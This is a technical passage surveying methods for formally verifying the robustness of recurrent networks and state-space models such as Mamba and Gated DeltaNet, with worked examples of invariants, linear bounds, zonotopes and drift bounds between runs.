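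Binary search no longer works when several memory units affect one another. In an example adapted from the paper, unit A computes max(0, a + b − x) and unit B computes max(0, −a + b + x), where a and b are the two stored values and x again lies between −3 and 3. With upper slopes of 8 for A and 0 for B, A's bound passes the inductive step, but B's fails because B can reach 3 at the first step. Raising B's slope to 3 fixes B's bound but makes A's fail. At t = 3, the bounds allow a to be 16 and b to be 6, so A can reach 25 at the next step, which exceeds its bound of 24.

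Jacoby and colleagues therefore solve for all the slopes of a layer at once with a mixed-integer program. The solver either returns slopes that work together or reports that none exist, and it can also minimize the gaps between upper and lower bounds. The program must include constraints for every step up to the maximum length, but it is still much smaller than an unrolled network because it covers only one layer. Solving it was never the bottleneck in their experiments.

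With several recurrent layers, the method bounds each layer using the bounds already proved for the layers below. In the paper's example, a second unit sums the outputs of the toy network's first unit, and the proposed bound on the second memory is 9(t − 1) for runs of five steps. The bound is true, but it fails the inductive check. At t = 4 it allows a stored value of 27, and the first unit can add 12, which gives 39 and exceeds the next step's bound of 36. In a real run the second memory holds at most 18 at that point, but the check can't use this fact. The smallest slope that passes is 12, which allows the second unit to reach 63 at step five, while the true maximum is 45. For a horizon of T steps the slope must be at least 3(T − 1), so a longer horizon also loosens the bounds on the early steps.

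### What the growing bounds could prove

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. Each had about 220 neurons, most in ordinary layers without memory, and one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 memory units. For each network they took 25 inputs, each repeated unchanged at every step, and tested every length from 2 to 20 steps. The solver checked whether changing each input number by up to 0.01 at each step could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first.

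This gave 2,850 queries. The tool proved robustness in 1,919 of them, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive, because either the network was not robust there or the invariants were too weak to prove that it was. The median query took 5.4 seconds and the slowest took 95 minutes. The table shows, for four of the lengths, how many of the 25 inputs the tool proved robust.

| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
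|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The overall rate of 67% depends heavily on the smallest networks. The first two rows account for half of all the proofs. For the network with eight memory units in one layer, the tool proved only 64 of 475 queries, or 13%.

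The method's main advantage is its speed on queries with many steps. Jacoby and colleagues trained a separate, smaller network because RNSVerify could not handle the others. On that network, their tool solved a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

The proof still covers only lengths up to a maximum that the analyst chooses at the start. This maximum appears in the final query and, for layers with several units, in the search for slopes. The template also makes long horizons difficult, because its bounds grow with t even if the memory does not. Suppose the toy unit halved its stored value at each step, computing max(0, m/2 + x). Its value would always stay below 6, and m ≤ 6 is an inductive invariant, since 6/2 + 3 = 6. But the template forces the bound to be zero at t = 1, so it can't express a positive constant. The best slope is 3, which gives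 a bound of 297 at t = 100. In Jacoby and colleagues' experiments, the proved bounds also kept loosening with t, although the neurons' values typically did not grow much.

### Linear bounds

Another group of methods tracks a set of possible values through the network, usually with bounds that are linear functions of the inputs. Unlike boxes, these bounds preserve some of the relations between units. For example, if two units store the same input, which lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero. A box allows any difference between −2 and 2, while linear bounds give zero because the input cancels.

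ReLU is not linear, but it lies between two straight lines on any interval. Lin and Hong (2026) give the formulas in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. If a unit's value v before the ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, both lines have slope u/(u − l), and the upper one is higher by −lu/(u − l). For example, if v lies between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75v and 0.75v + 0.75. If zero is not strictly inside the interval, ReLU is a straight line there and needs no approximation.

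To bound an output from above, the analysis starts at the last step. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line where the output increases with that unit, and with its lower line where the output decreases. It then writes each v in terms of the previous step's state and the current input, and repeats both operations until it reaches the first step. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over all allowed inputs is easy to calculate. The same procedure with the lines exchanged gives a lower bound. If the lower bound for the correct label exceeds the upper bound for every other label, the analysis has produced a certificate, a computed bound that proves the property for every allowed input.

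The gap between the lines adds error at every unit whose interval crosses zero, and the recurrence carries each error forward. If a unit has a gap of 0.75 and each later step multiplies it by 0.9, the gap contributes 0.26 to the final bound after ten steps. If each step multiplies it by 1.2, the contribution is 4.6. The errors also widen later intervals, so more of them cross zero and the gaps between their lines grow.

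LSTMs add another difficulty because they multiply quantities that both depend on the state. The cell, an LSTM's long-term memory, updates coordinate by coordinate as c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t, where the gates f_t and i_t depend on the previous output. Boxes give especially loose bounds here because they treat a gate and the value it multiplies as unrelated. A product such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y), where sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, forms a curved surface over the x–y plane. A linear bound on it is a plane that stays above or below that surface.

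*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how tools have chosen these planes. POPQORN (2019) was the first to apply this kind of analysis to recurrent networks, but it could handle only a limited number of neurons and its bounds could be very loose. Cert-RNN (2021) used tangents for the S-shaped functions and treated products case by case. Prover (2021) found the upper and lower planes separately, by minimizing their distance from the surface at sampled points. Because a plane can satisfy the constraints at every sampled point and still cut through the surface elsewhere, Prover then checked for this and shifted the plane if necessary.

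Lin and colleagues' tool, DeepPrism, chooses the two planes together by minimizing a combination of the distance between them at the center of the region and a measure of how steeply they tilt. In a test on handwritten digits, an LSTM with one layer of 32 units received each image as four frames, and the allowed change was 0.012. DeepPrism verified 83% of the images and Prover 45%. With three such layers, the rates were 59% and 25%. Increasing the number of frames from four to seven in the one-layer network lowered both tools' rates by about 30 percentage points, to 53% and 14%. DeepPrism's advantage was much smaller in speech recognition, where it verified 46% and Prover 44% in one test.

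Dividing the region under the surface and computing candidate planes for each part can also produce better planes. With 16 parts, and a larger allowed change of 0.020, DeepPrism verified 64% of the digits on a two-layer network, compared with 18% with two parts. It took 1.8 to 2.7 times as long. Prover can use the same technique, and with it the two tools performed about equally well. Much of DeepPrism's advantage therefore depends on using a single pair of planes.

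Linear bounds are also central to α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 international competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' descriptions of their tools. These descriptions list recurrent networks among the architectures supported by α,β-CROWN, third-placed PyRAT and fifth-placed NNV.

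### Splitting the cases that cause the error

When linear bounds fail to prove a property, Lin and Hong pick a unit whose value before the ReLU could be positive or negative, and split the analysis into two branches. The value is zero or more in one branch and zero or less in the other. ReLU is a straight line in each branch, so the linear bounds add no error at this unit. Proving the property in both branches proves it overall.

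They illustrate this with made-up numbers for a two-step network. Linear bounds give at least 0.18 for the correct label's score and at most 0.21 for its strongest rival, so they don't certify the prediction. After a split at one unit in the first step, the bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in one branch, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the correct label scores highest in both. Splitting early tightens the bounds at every later step, but each split can double the computation. Lin and Hong therefore use SHAP, which estimates how much each unit contributes to an output, to select a few units, and split those in order of time.

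In their experiments, they increased the allowed change ε in steps of 0.001 until linear bounds failed, then tried splitting at that value. They counted an input as recovered if the proof succeeded with splitting, so a recovery may extend the certified ε by as little as 0.001.

On small images, splitting recovered fewer inputs at 32 steps than at eight. For a ReLU network with 16 units, it recovered 24 of the 43 failures among 50 inputs at eight steps, and 18 of 50 at 32. With 128 units, it recovered 25 of 50 at eight steps and 4 of 50 at 32. The longest sequences were pen strokes of 45 steps, where splitting recovered 6 of 50 inputs for a ReLU network with 128 units and 1 of 50 for a tanh network.

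LSTMs were harder to verify, even at much shorter lengths. With eight units, splitting completed 38 of 49 failed proofs at two steps but only 15 of 50 at seven. Lin and Hong note that each additional step adds four gate approximations, and that a single split then removes a smaller share of the total error. A proof that fails even after splitting does not show that the network is vulnerable.

### Stars and hybrid zonotopes

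Instead of bounding one output at a time, an analysis can describe the whole set of possible states. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + ξ_1 g_1 + … + ξ_k g_k,

where c is the center, the vectors g_i are called generators, and each coefficient ξ_i can be anything between −1 and 1. Two units that store the same input, for example, need only one generator, (1, 1). A linear operation such as a rotation maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so rotating the state adds no error, unlike with a box. ReLU still requires an approximation. RNN-Guard, which DeepPrism and Prover both outperformed in the test on digits, uses a variant of zonotopes.

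A star set has the same form but allows any linear constraints on the coefficients, which lets the analysis handle ReLU exactly. If a unit's value can be positive or negative, the analysis cuts the star in two at zero, leaves one part unchanged and sets that coordinate to zero in the other. Both parts are still stars. But if two units cross zero at each of 20 steps, the analysis can produce as many as 2^40 stars, or about a trillion. The analysis can instead keep one star and enclose the ReLU's bent line in a triangle, which saves memory but introduces an error at each crossing.

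Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit Tran and colleagues (2023) with applying star sets to recurrent networks, and Choi and colleagues (2025) with a sparse version that scales better. Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, extend star sets to LSTMs. They report that, for a classifier of spoken vowels with sequences of 7 to 29 points, 74.86% of the test sequences withstood noise of up to half the mean value in every feature at every point.

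That figure depends on a rule that, as printed, is not sound in general. Pal and Johnson assume that multiplying two stars coordinate by coordinate always gives another star. Their stars are convex, meaning they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points, but the product of two convex sets may not be convex. For example, multiplying each point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by every point on that segment gives a set that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). Results for LSTMs that depend on the rule are therefore not reliable certificates.

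Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes, which also have coefficients restricted to −1 or 1 and linear equations that connect the coefficients. This lets one hybrid zonotope represent many separate pieces, including both branches of a ReLU. Each ReLU whose input range crosses zero adds one two-valued coefficient, four ordinary ones and three equations, so the description grows in proportion to the number of these ReLUs. The number of pieces can still double with each one.

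A recurrent layer combines its own previous state with the current output of the layer below. An analysis that stored the set of possible values for each separately would also combine values that can't occur together. Zhang and Xu keep the equations the two sets share, so that every combined pair comes from the same starting state. For ReLU networks, this gives the exact reachable set. The method also works backward, from a set of unsafe states to all the starting states that lead to them.

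To limit the computation, the user can set a maximum number of two-valued coefficients. The method ranks the crossing ReLUs by the area of the triangle that would replace each, exactly represents those with the largest triangles, and approximates the others. The resulting set is larger than the true reachable set but still contains it.

Their main example is two carts joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 memory units models the carts, another with 8 models their controller, and each network's output feeds the other. Over five steps, nine ReLUs cross zero, so nine two-valued coefficients are enough to represent the sets exactly. Limiting the number of these coefficients to two made the sets visibly larger. The proof is about the networks, so it applies to real carts only as far as the first network describes them accurately.

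Although this method doesn't copy the network, the set's description gets longer as more ReLUs cross zero. Checking safety also requires solving a separate mixed-integer program for each step after the first. The method is therefore exact for short runs of small networks, but it doesn't give an invariant for runs of unlimited length.

### Guarantees for every length

An analysis can cover sequences of every length by enlarging a set of states until no step leads outside it. Each round applies one step to the current set, for all allowed inputs, and adds the resulting states. When no new states appear, the set is closed under the step, so it is an inductive invariant. Jacoby and colleagues cite a method by Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) that searches for invariants this way in recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. The method uses polytopes, which are sets bounded by flat faces.

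The rounds may never end. For the loop x ← u − x/2, with u between −1 and 1, they produce growing intervals that approach [−2, 2] but never reach it. Program analyzers handle this by widening, which means jumping to a larger set and testing whether it is closed. Jumping to [−2.1, 2.1] works here because one step maps it into [−2.05, 2.05]. Once a set passes this test, errors no longer accumulate with the length of the run. But if the jump is too large, the set can be too loose to be useful, as [−5, 5] was for this loop.

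The faces of a polytope can have any angle, so a polytope can express relations between coordinates that a box loses. Polytopes can also require a lot of computation, because some operations need the corners as well as the faces, and even a cube has over a billion corners in 30 dimensions.

Akintunde's line of work on agents has also gone beyond bounded runs. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio combine a more efficient mixed-integer method for bounded runs with a sound algorithm for unbounded ones. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, identifies the unbounded algorithm as a search for inductive invariants. It extends the approach to several agents and to all properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.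 These include unbounded liveness properties, such as "the agent always eventually returns to its base". The framework also covers agents based on state-space models.

A different approach is to learn a finite automaton from the network and verify that instead. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Parity, for example, needs two states, "odd" and "even". A learning program can run the network on many strings, build a small automaton that gives the same answers, and look for further strings on which the two disagree. The automaton is then easy to check for strings of every length, because a computer can search all its states and transitions.

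The resulting proof is about the automaton, though, and testing can't establish that the network always matches it. A network that checks whether brackets are balanced might behave like a five-state automaton on every test string and differ from it on the first string with deeper nesting. Approximation errors don't build up from step to step as they do with linear bounds, but there is an unknown risk that the network and the automaton differ on some untested string.

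One can prove that the network agrees with the automaton by assigning a set of network states to each automaton state. The network's starting state must lie in the set for the automaton's starting state. From any point in a set, reading any symbol must take the network into the set for the automaton's next state. At every point in a set, the network must also give the same answer as the automaton gives in the corresponding state. If all these checks succeed, the sets together form an inductive invariant, and the network and automaton agree on inputs of every length.

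Such an invariant can be tighter than a single box. Suppose a network stores a value near 1 after reading an even number of ones and near −1 after reading an odd number. The intervals [0.9, 1.1] and [−1.1, −0.9] separate the two cases, but any single interval that contains both also contains zero, where the network's answer may be wrong.

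## One recurrent channel: when a fixed set contains every future state

Finding an invariant for a classical recurrent network requires a search, which often fails. For a single channel of Mamba, meaning one coordinate of the recurrent state, an invariant follows directly from the form of the update. Each coordinate evolves separately from the others once the layer's inputs are fixed.

### A weighted average stays in the interval

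Mamba's update comes from a differential equation, h′ = −rh + Bx, in which the state h decays at rate r while the input x pushes it with weight B. To turn this into a step, one holds the input constant for a time Δ and solves the equation exactly, which engineers call a zero-order hold. The result is

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) c_t, where a_t = exp(−rΔ_t) and c_t = B_t x_t / r.

The decay a_t lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a target c_t. A larger step size moves the state closer to the target.

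Suppose every target lies in [−M, M]. The starting state 0 also lies there, and each later state is a weighted average of the previous state and a target, so it stays in the interval. Therefore |h_t| ≤ M at every length. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, credit this argument to earlier work and have checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle. The argument holds however slowly the channel forgets, because a channel that forgets little also takes in little.

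The minGRU layer has the same form, with its candidate as the target.

The bound M has to hold for every input, and B_t and x_t both depend on the input. Layer normalization makes such a bound possible. It is the first operation in each block of Humphries and Midgley's models, and it shifts and scales a vector of d numbers so that they sum to zero and their squares sum to less than d. If one of the numbers is z, the other d − 1 must sum to −z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(d − 1). The sum of all d squares is then at least z²d/(d − 1). Since this sum is less than d, z² < d − 1. With 64 numbers, none can exceed 7.94 in absolute value, whatever the text. The learned scale and shift that follow are constants. Interval arithmetic then carries these limits through the block's projections, convolution and activation functions to B_t and x_t, and M is the largest possible value of |B_t x_t|/r.

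Humphries and Midgley get the exact limit on the result of the projection right after the normalization by using the fact that the squares of the normalized numbers have a bounded sum. For example, suppose the projection has 64 weights, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. The squares of the 64 normalized numbers sum to less than 64, which gives a limit of 6.4. Bounding each number separately gives 50.8, because it allows all 64 to be near 7.94 in magnitude at once.

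### The update in the released code

Mamba's released code keeps the decay a_t but writes Δ_t B_t x_t instead of (1 − a_t)B_t x_t/r. The update is still a weighted average of the old state and a target, but the target is now larger by the factor

Ψ(rΔ) = rΔ / (1 − exp(−rΔ)).

This factor is 1.05 when rΔ is 0.1, 2.3 when it is 2, and about 10 when it is 10. It grows without limit because a long step can at most erase the old state, but it multiplies the input by the full step size. A channel with r = 1, a step size of 10 and a constant input B_t x_t of 1 settles at about 10, while the exact solution settles at 1.

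The invariant for the released code therefore needs an upper bound on the step size, but no lower bound. If rΔ never exceeds some limit, the state stays within M times the value of Ψ at that limit. Mamba computes Δ with softplus, a smooth function that is always positive and grows roughly in proportion to large inputs. Normalization bounds softplus's input, so Δ always has an upper limit in a trained model, though it may be large.

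### Steady-state intervals

Not every recurrent layer ties its write to its decay, and an analysis may know the two only as separate intervals. Consider h ← ah + u, where a can be anything between a_lo and a_hi, with 0 ≤ a_lo and a_hi < 1. Let a_c and a_w be the center and half-width of this interval, and u_c and u_w those of the interval for u. If h lies within w of a center m, Xie and Alanwar enclose the next state in an interval with

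m′ = a_c m + u_c and w′ = a_hi w + a_w |m| + u_w.

The new half-width is the old one after decay, plus the effect of not knowing the decay exactly, plus the uncertainty in the write. Repeating the step leads to fixed values,

m* = u_c/(1 − a_c) and w* = (a_w |m*| + u_w)/(1 − a_hi).

Suppose the decay lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and the write between 0.9 and 1.1. Then the center is m* = 1/0.15 = 6.67 and the half-width is w* = (0.05 × 6.67 + 0.1)/0.1 = 4.33, so the interval is [2.33, 11]. The upper end is exact, because a channel that always has decay 0.9 and write 1.1 approaches 11. The lower end is loose, because the formula uses the same half-width on both sides. In the long run the state can't fall below 0.9/(1 − 0.8) = 4.5, and tracking the two endpoints separately gives [4.5, 11].

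No allowed step leaves [2.33, 11], but this interval isn't an inductive invariant because it doesn't contain the starting state 0. The interval [0, 11] is one, because it contains 0 and, from any state in it, the next state is at least 0.9 and at most 0.9 × 11 + 1.1 = 11.

Dividing by 1 − a_hi can make the steady-state interval very wide in slow channels. If the decay is fixed at 0.999 and the write has a half-width of 0.1, the steady-state half-width is 100. In Mamba and minGRU, however, the numerator shrinks too. Xie and Alanwar prove that if the number from which the layer computes its decay varies over a range of width η, the decay varies by at most (e^η − 1)(1 − a_hi), which is about 0.0001 for η = 0.1 and a_hi = 0.999. The write has a bound of the same kind, so the steady-state interval stays finite however slow the channel becomes.

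The steady-state interval can still be far too wide. For a Mamba channel with exact zero-order hold, a decay a between 0.5 and 0.9, and targets c between −1 and 1, the weighted-average argument gives |h| ≤ 1. If we bound the write (1 − a)c separately from the decay, the write lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and the steady-state interval is ±0.5/(1 − 0.9), or ±5. This calculation combines a decay of 0.9 with a write of 0.5, but a write that large requires a decay of 0.5.

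Humphries and Midgley measured this loss in a small Mamba-type model trained on stock-market order data, with step sizes restricted to between 0.001 and 0.1. Ordinary interval propagation gave state bounds about 95 times as large as the invariant's. A person can easily avoid the loss by treating a as one variable in ah + (1 − a)c, instead of bounding its two occurrences separately, but a tool won't necessarily do this automatically.

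### Where boxes lose nothing over time

The loss in the last example happens within a step, but errors may also compound from step to step. Xie and Alanwar call a family of shapes exact in time if the enclosure after any number of steps is the best available, given the intervals for the decays and writes at each step.

In Mamba and minGRU, the recurrence adds no error to the boxes, even over a million tokens. Each channel has its own update, and its reachable states form an interval, which arithmetic on the two endpoints computes exactly. This also holds for a single channel with a negative decay, such as the loop x ← u − x/2, where the steady-state half-width is 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2 and the interval is again [−2, 2]. The 95-fold loss comes entirely from treating decays and writes as unrelated.

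Channels may even mix, as long as no weight in the matrix is negative. Raising any coordinate of the old state then never lowers a coordinate of the new one, so the upper and lower corners of the box are both reachable states.

Negative weights can make the computed box wider than necessary. For a fixed matrix T, the effect of an input two steps later depends on T², in which positive and negative terms can cancel. Box arithmetic takes absolute values before multiplying, so these terms add instead of canceling. The extra width is called wrapping.

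### Rotating states

Xie and Alanwar illustrate wrapping with a state of two numbers and the matrix

U = 0.6 × (1 1; −1 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. At each step the state becomes Uh plus an input x times the vector (0.5, 0.5), where x lies between −ε and ε.

The matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, or 0.849. Each input's contribution therefore shrinks by about 15% per step, and the state's length never exceeds 4.67ε. A box around the state keeps growing, however, because the smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide. Together with the shrinking, this gives a net growth factor of 1.2 per step. The box's half-width after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is 13ε after 10 steps and about 207 million ε after 100.

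This example tests a claim by Thapliyal (2026) in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*. Thapliyal studies classifiers whose state follows h ← Ah + Bx with fixed matrices, and allows every input coordinate to change by up to δ at every step. Let ‖·‖ be the row-sum norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix. Thapliyal correctly states that if ‖A‖ < 1, the half-width of the state's box stays below δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖). Thapliyal also states that once ‖A‖ reaches 1, the reachable interval grows exponentially and certification is impossible by any method.

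The matrix U has a row-sum norm of 1.2 and the boxes diverge, but the true reachable set always stays within 4.67ε. A classifier that reads its answer from this state and has a large enough margin is therefore robust at every length, and an analysis that uses a better shape than a box can prove it.

The claim is too strong even for boxes. Let A have rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), and let each coordinate receive an input between −1 and 1. The row-sum norm is 1.5, but the second coordinate's half-width settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and the first settles at (2 + 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 6. Thapliyal's proof bounds the box from above by a geometric series that diverges when the norm is 1 or more, which does not show that the box itself diverges.

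The spectral radius of a matrix is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which determines whether repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector. The true reachable set stays bounded if the spectral radius of A is below 1. Boxes stay bounded if the spectral radius is still below 1 when each entry of A is replaced by its absolute value. Both conditions hold if the row-sum norm of A is below 1, but they can also hold when it is not.

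| Rows of A | Row-sum norm | Spectral radius without signs | Spectral radius | Boxes | True reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3), (−0.3, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 | bounded | bounded |
| (0.5, 1), (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | bounded | bounded |
| (0.6, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.85 | diverge | bounded |
| (1.1, 0), (0, 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | diverge | unbounded |

The three numbers are equal for real diagonal matrices, so the threshold at 1 is correct for them. Thapliyal's jailbreak detector has real diagonal layers, but the smaller classifier that the theorem covers has a full matrix.

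Thapliyal also describes box propagation as exact for linear systems, which is true of each single step but not always of two steps together. A single step is exact in the sense that it returns the smallest box around the image of the previous box. With U, the second coordinate after two steps is half the latest input, because the earlier input's contribution cancels. Its true range is ±0.5ε, but box propagation gives ±1.1ε.

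### Disks

If we treat the pair of coordinates as one complex number, a rotation with decay becomes multiplication by a complex number λ, which maps a disk of radius ρ to a disk of radius |λ|ρ. If the state lies in a disk of radius ρ and the input moves it by at most s in either direction along some line, the next state therefore lies in a disk of radius |λ|ρ + s. For U, this radius approaches 4.67ε over successive steps and never exceeds it.

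The only loss of precision comes from replacing each input's line segment with a disk. Xie and Alanwar show that the resulting radius is at most π/2, or about 1.57, times the distance from the center to the farthest reachable state, for sequences of any length. The factor is π/2 because a segment's extent, averaged over all directions, is 2/π of its length, so in some direction the segments' combined extent is at least 2/π of their total length.

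The bound applies only to the radius, so a disk can still be useless in a particular direction. If a single input moves only the imaginary part of the state and the layer reads only the real part, the true effect is zero. A box gives zero here, but a disk does not, because its radius is the same in both directions.

Each step scales the box by a factor of |λ|(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), where θ is the angle of the rotation. This factor is at most √2 times |λ|, and it exceeds 1 in many trained channels because they decay slowly. In two complex-valued state-space models that Xie and Alanwar trained, the factor was 1 or more in 86 to 87% of the channels of every layer, so those channels have no finite invariant box.

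Those models have fixed rotations, but Mamba-3 computes its angles from the text, so the π/2 guarantee fails. Suppose the state starts somewhere in a disk of radius 1 around the point 1, receives no further input, and at each step either stays put or rotates by an angle ϑ. Every reachable state lies within a distance of 2 from the origin, but the analysis must enclose both outcomes in one disk at each step, and that disk's radius approaches 1 + cot(ϑ/4). The limit is 24 for a 10-degree angle and 230 for a 1-degree angle, though the radius takes longer to grow with the smaller angle. Xie and Alanwar leave open which shape, if any, can closely enclose the states of such layers.

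A disk centered on the origin can still serve as a cruder invariant, because rotating it by any angle leaves it unchanged. If each write has length at most (1 − a)M, where a is the decay at that step, then a state of length at most M has a successor of length at most aM + (1 − a)M = M. This bounds the state's length but gives no information about its direction.

### Gated cells

In LSTMs and GRUs, the step also applies S-shaped functions to the old state, and these limit how far a box can grow. The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1, so a bounded invariant box always exists, but it may be too wide to prove anything.

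Xie and Alanwar construct a two-unit LSTM for which the box can be far wider than the range of outputs the network produces. Its gates are constant, and its candidate values depend on the previous output through the same matrix U. The network contracts, meaning that it brings any two states closer together over time, and inputs between −ε and ε produce outputs that vary by an amount proportional to ε. The box, however, grows by about 20% per step until tanh limits it, and its final width is at least 0.943 for every ε > 0. With ε at 10⁻⁸, the box reaches half its final width after 90 steps, while 2,000 randomly chosen input sequences produced outputs that differed by less than 4 × 10⁻⁸.

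Trained LSTMs and GRUs show the same pattern. On a typical film review, small differences between two states shrank as the model read on, while the corresponding box widths grew by a factor of 1.17 to 2.3 per token. In the constructed LSTM, the cause is a recurrent matrix with entries of both signs rather than gating, since the gates are constant. Classical recurrent networks usually have such a matrix, but Mamba does not.

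### The delta rule and the Euclidean ball

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen's hybrid models, is neither diagonal nor a fixed rotation. The bounds in this subsection are worked out from its update rule and do not come from a paper. Each column s of its state matrix evolves separately as

s ← g(s − β(k·s)k) + βvk,

where the key k has length 1, the decay g and the write strength β lie between 0 and 1, and v is one coordinate of the value. Let V be the largest possible size of v.

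Boxes are a poor choice for this layer because they can grow at every token even though the erase never lengthens a vector. Suppose the key has 128 equal entries and β = 1. The erase matrix I − kkᵀ then has entries of 127/128 on the diagonal and −1/128 elsewhere. The absolute values in each row sum to 1.98, so the box nearly doubles in width at every token.

That suggests a ball, the set of all s with length at most R. Each s splits into a part of size p along the key and a perpendicular part of size q. After the step, p becomes g(1 − β)p + βv and q becomes gq.

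Without decay, the state can grow without bound. If g = β = 1 and each new key is perpendicular to the current state, the erase removes nothing and the write adds V² to the squared length. After n tokens the length is V√n, so no bounded set of any shape contains every future state. This growth occurs only if some text makes the layer produce such keys, but an analysis that allows arbitrary keys can't rule it out.

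With decay, the largest possible squared length after a step with β = 1 is V² + g²R². This is at most R² exactly when

R ≥ V/√(1 − g²).

When β is less than 1, the worst case over p adds at most V²β/(2 − β), which is less than V², so the same R works for every β. It is also the smallest R that works when β can be 1, because perpendicular keys can bring the state's length arbitrarily close to R. The result extends to Kimi Delta Attention, where each row has its own decay, if g is the largest of these decays.

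A decay of 0.969, the median that Yu and colleagues found in Qwen3-Next, gives R = 4V. Adding the lengths of the decayed state and the write would instead give V/(1 − g), or 32V. But the invariant must hold for the largest decay any input can produce, and at 0.9999 the radius is 71V. Unlike Mamba's write, this layer's write does not shrink as the decay approaches 1, so the size of the invariant depends on how close to 1 an input can push the decay.

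### How far apart two runs can drift

A bound on the state alone allows two runs that both stay in [−M, M] to differ by as much as 2M, even when their inputs barely differ. A robustness proof needs a bound on this difference that shrinks with the change in the input.

Let h be the state in one run of a Mamba channel and h̃ the state in another, with decays a and ã and targets c and c̃. Subtracting one update from the other gives

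h_t − h̃_t = a_t(h_{t−1} − h̃_{t−1}) + (1 − a_t)(c_t − c̃_t) + (a_t − ã_t)(h̃_{t−1} − c̃_t).

The first term is the old gap after decay, and the second is the effect of the different targets. The third exists because Mamba is selective, meaning that a different input also changes the decay. Since h̃ and c̃ both lie in [−M, M], this term is at most 2M|a_t − ã_t|.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, bound the gap by a quantity that grows linearly with sequence length. According to Humphries and Midgley, the growth comes from measuring the change in step size by subtraction. If the two step sizes differ by at most a fixed amount, the decays can differ by up to r times that amount at every step. When the step sizes are tiny, the channel's state hardly decays, so the contributions of these differences to the gap add up. A positive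 lower limit on the step size stops the growth, but the bound then levels off at a value inversely proportional to that limit. Softplus can return extremely small values, and in one model trained by Humphries and Midgley, the lower limit they could prove was about 10⁻²¹.

They measure the change as a ratio instead. Suppose the two step sizes differ by at most a factor of e^ρ at every step. Their key lemma is that

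|a_t − ã_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t).

The proof uses the fact that the curve 1 − exp(−y) starts at zero and bends downward, so if y grows by some factor, the curve's height grows by at most the same factor. Here y is rΔ and the height is 1 − a, the weight on the target. Raising the step size by 10% therefore raises this weight by at most 10%, and the decay a falls by the same absolute amount.

With this lemma, the second and third terms both carry the factor 1 − a_t. If the targets differ by at most η, then

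|h_t − h̃_t| ≤ a_t|h_{t−1} − h̃_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t)E, where E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and E, so two runs that start from the same state never differ by more than E, by the same argument that kept the state within M. The errors don't accumulate because a step that preserves nearly all of the old gap also adds almost no new error. The pairs (h, h̃) with |h̃| ≤ M and |h − h̃| ≤ E form an invariant set, which no allowed step of the two runs can leave.

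When M = 1, the targets are equal and the step sizes are within 1% of each other, E is about 0.02. An example with rΔ = 0.0001 shows how the two measures differ. Adding 0.01 to rΔ changes the decay by 99.5 times the weight on the target, while multiplying rΔ by e^0.1 changes the decay by at most 0.105 times that weight.

The bound is close to the best possible. In a construction by Humphries and Midgley, the target alternates between M and −M, and the steps are very small. One run takes slightly longer steps toward M, and the other toward −M. If the longer steps are e^ρ times the shorter ones, the first run stays near M(e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1) and the second near minus that value. The gap between them approaches 2M tanh(ρ/2), or η + 2M tanh(ρ/2) if the targets also differ by η. When η is zero and ρ is small, the gap is about half of E. A numerical search over sequences of up to 1,000 steps found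 no larger gap, though nobody has proved that none exists. E is useless once ρ is above 0.69, because 2M(e^ρ − 1) then exceeds the trivial bound of 2M.

Humphries and Midgley compared E with a slightly sharpened version of the older type of bound, using a single channel with r = 1, M = 1 and ρ = 0.01. With step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, the older bound was smaller than E for the first 38 steps and eventually leveled off at about 26 times E. With softplus, it was larger than E from the second step on and more than 2,600 times E after 3,000 steps.

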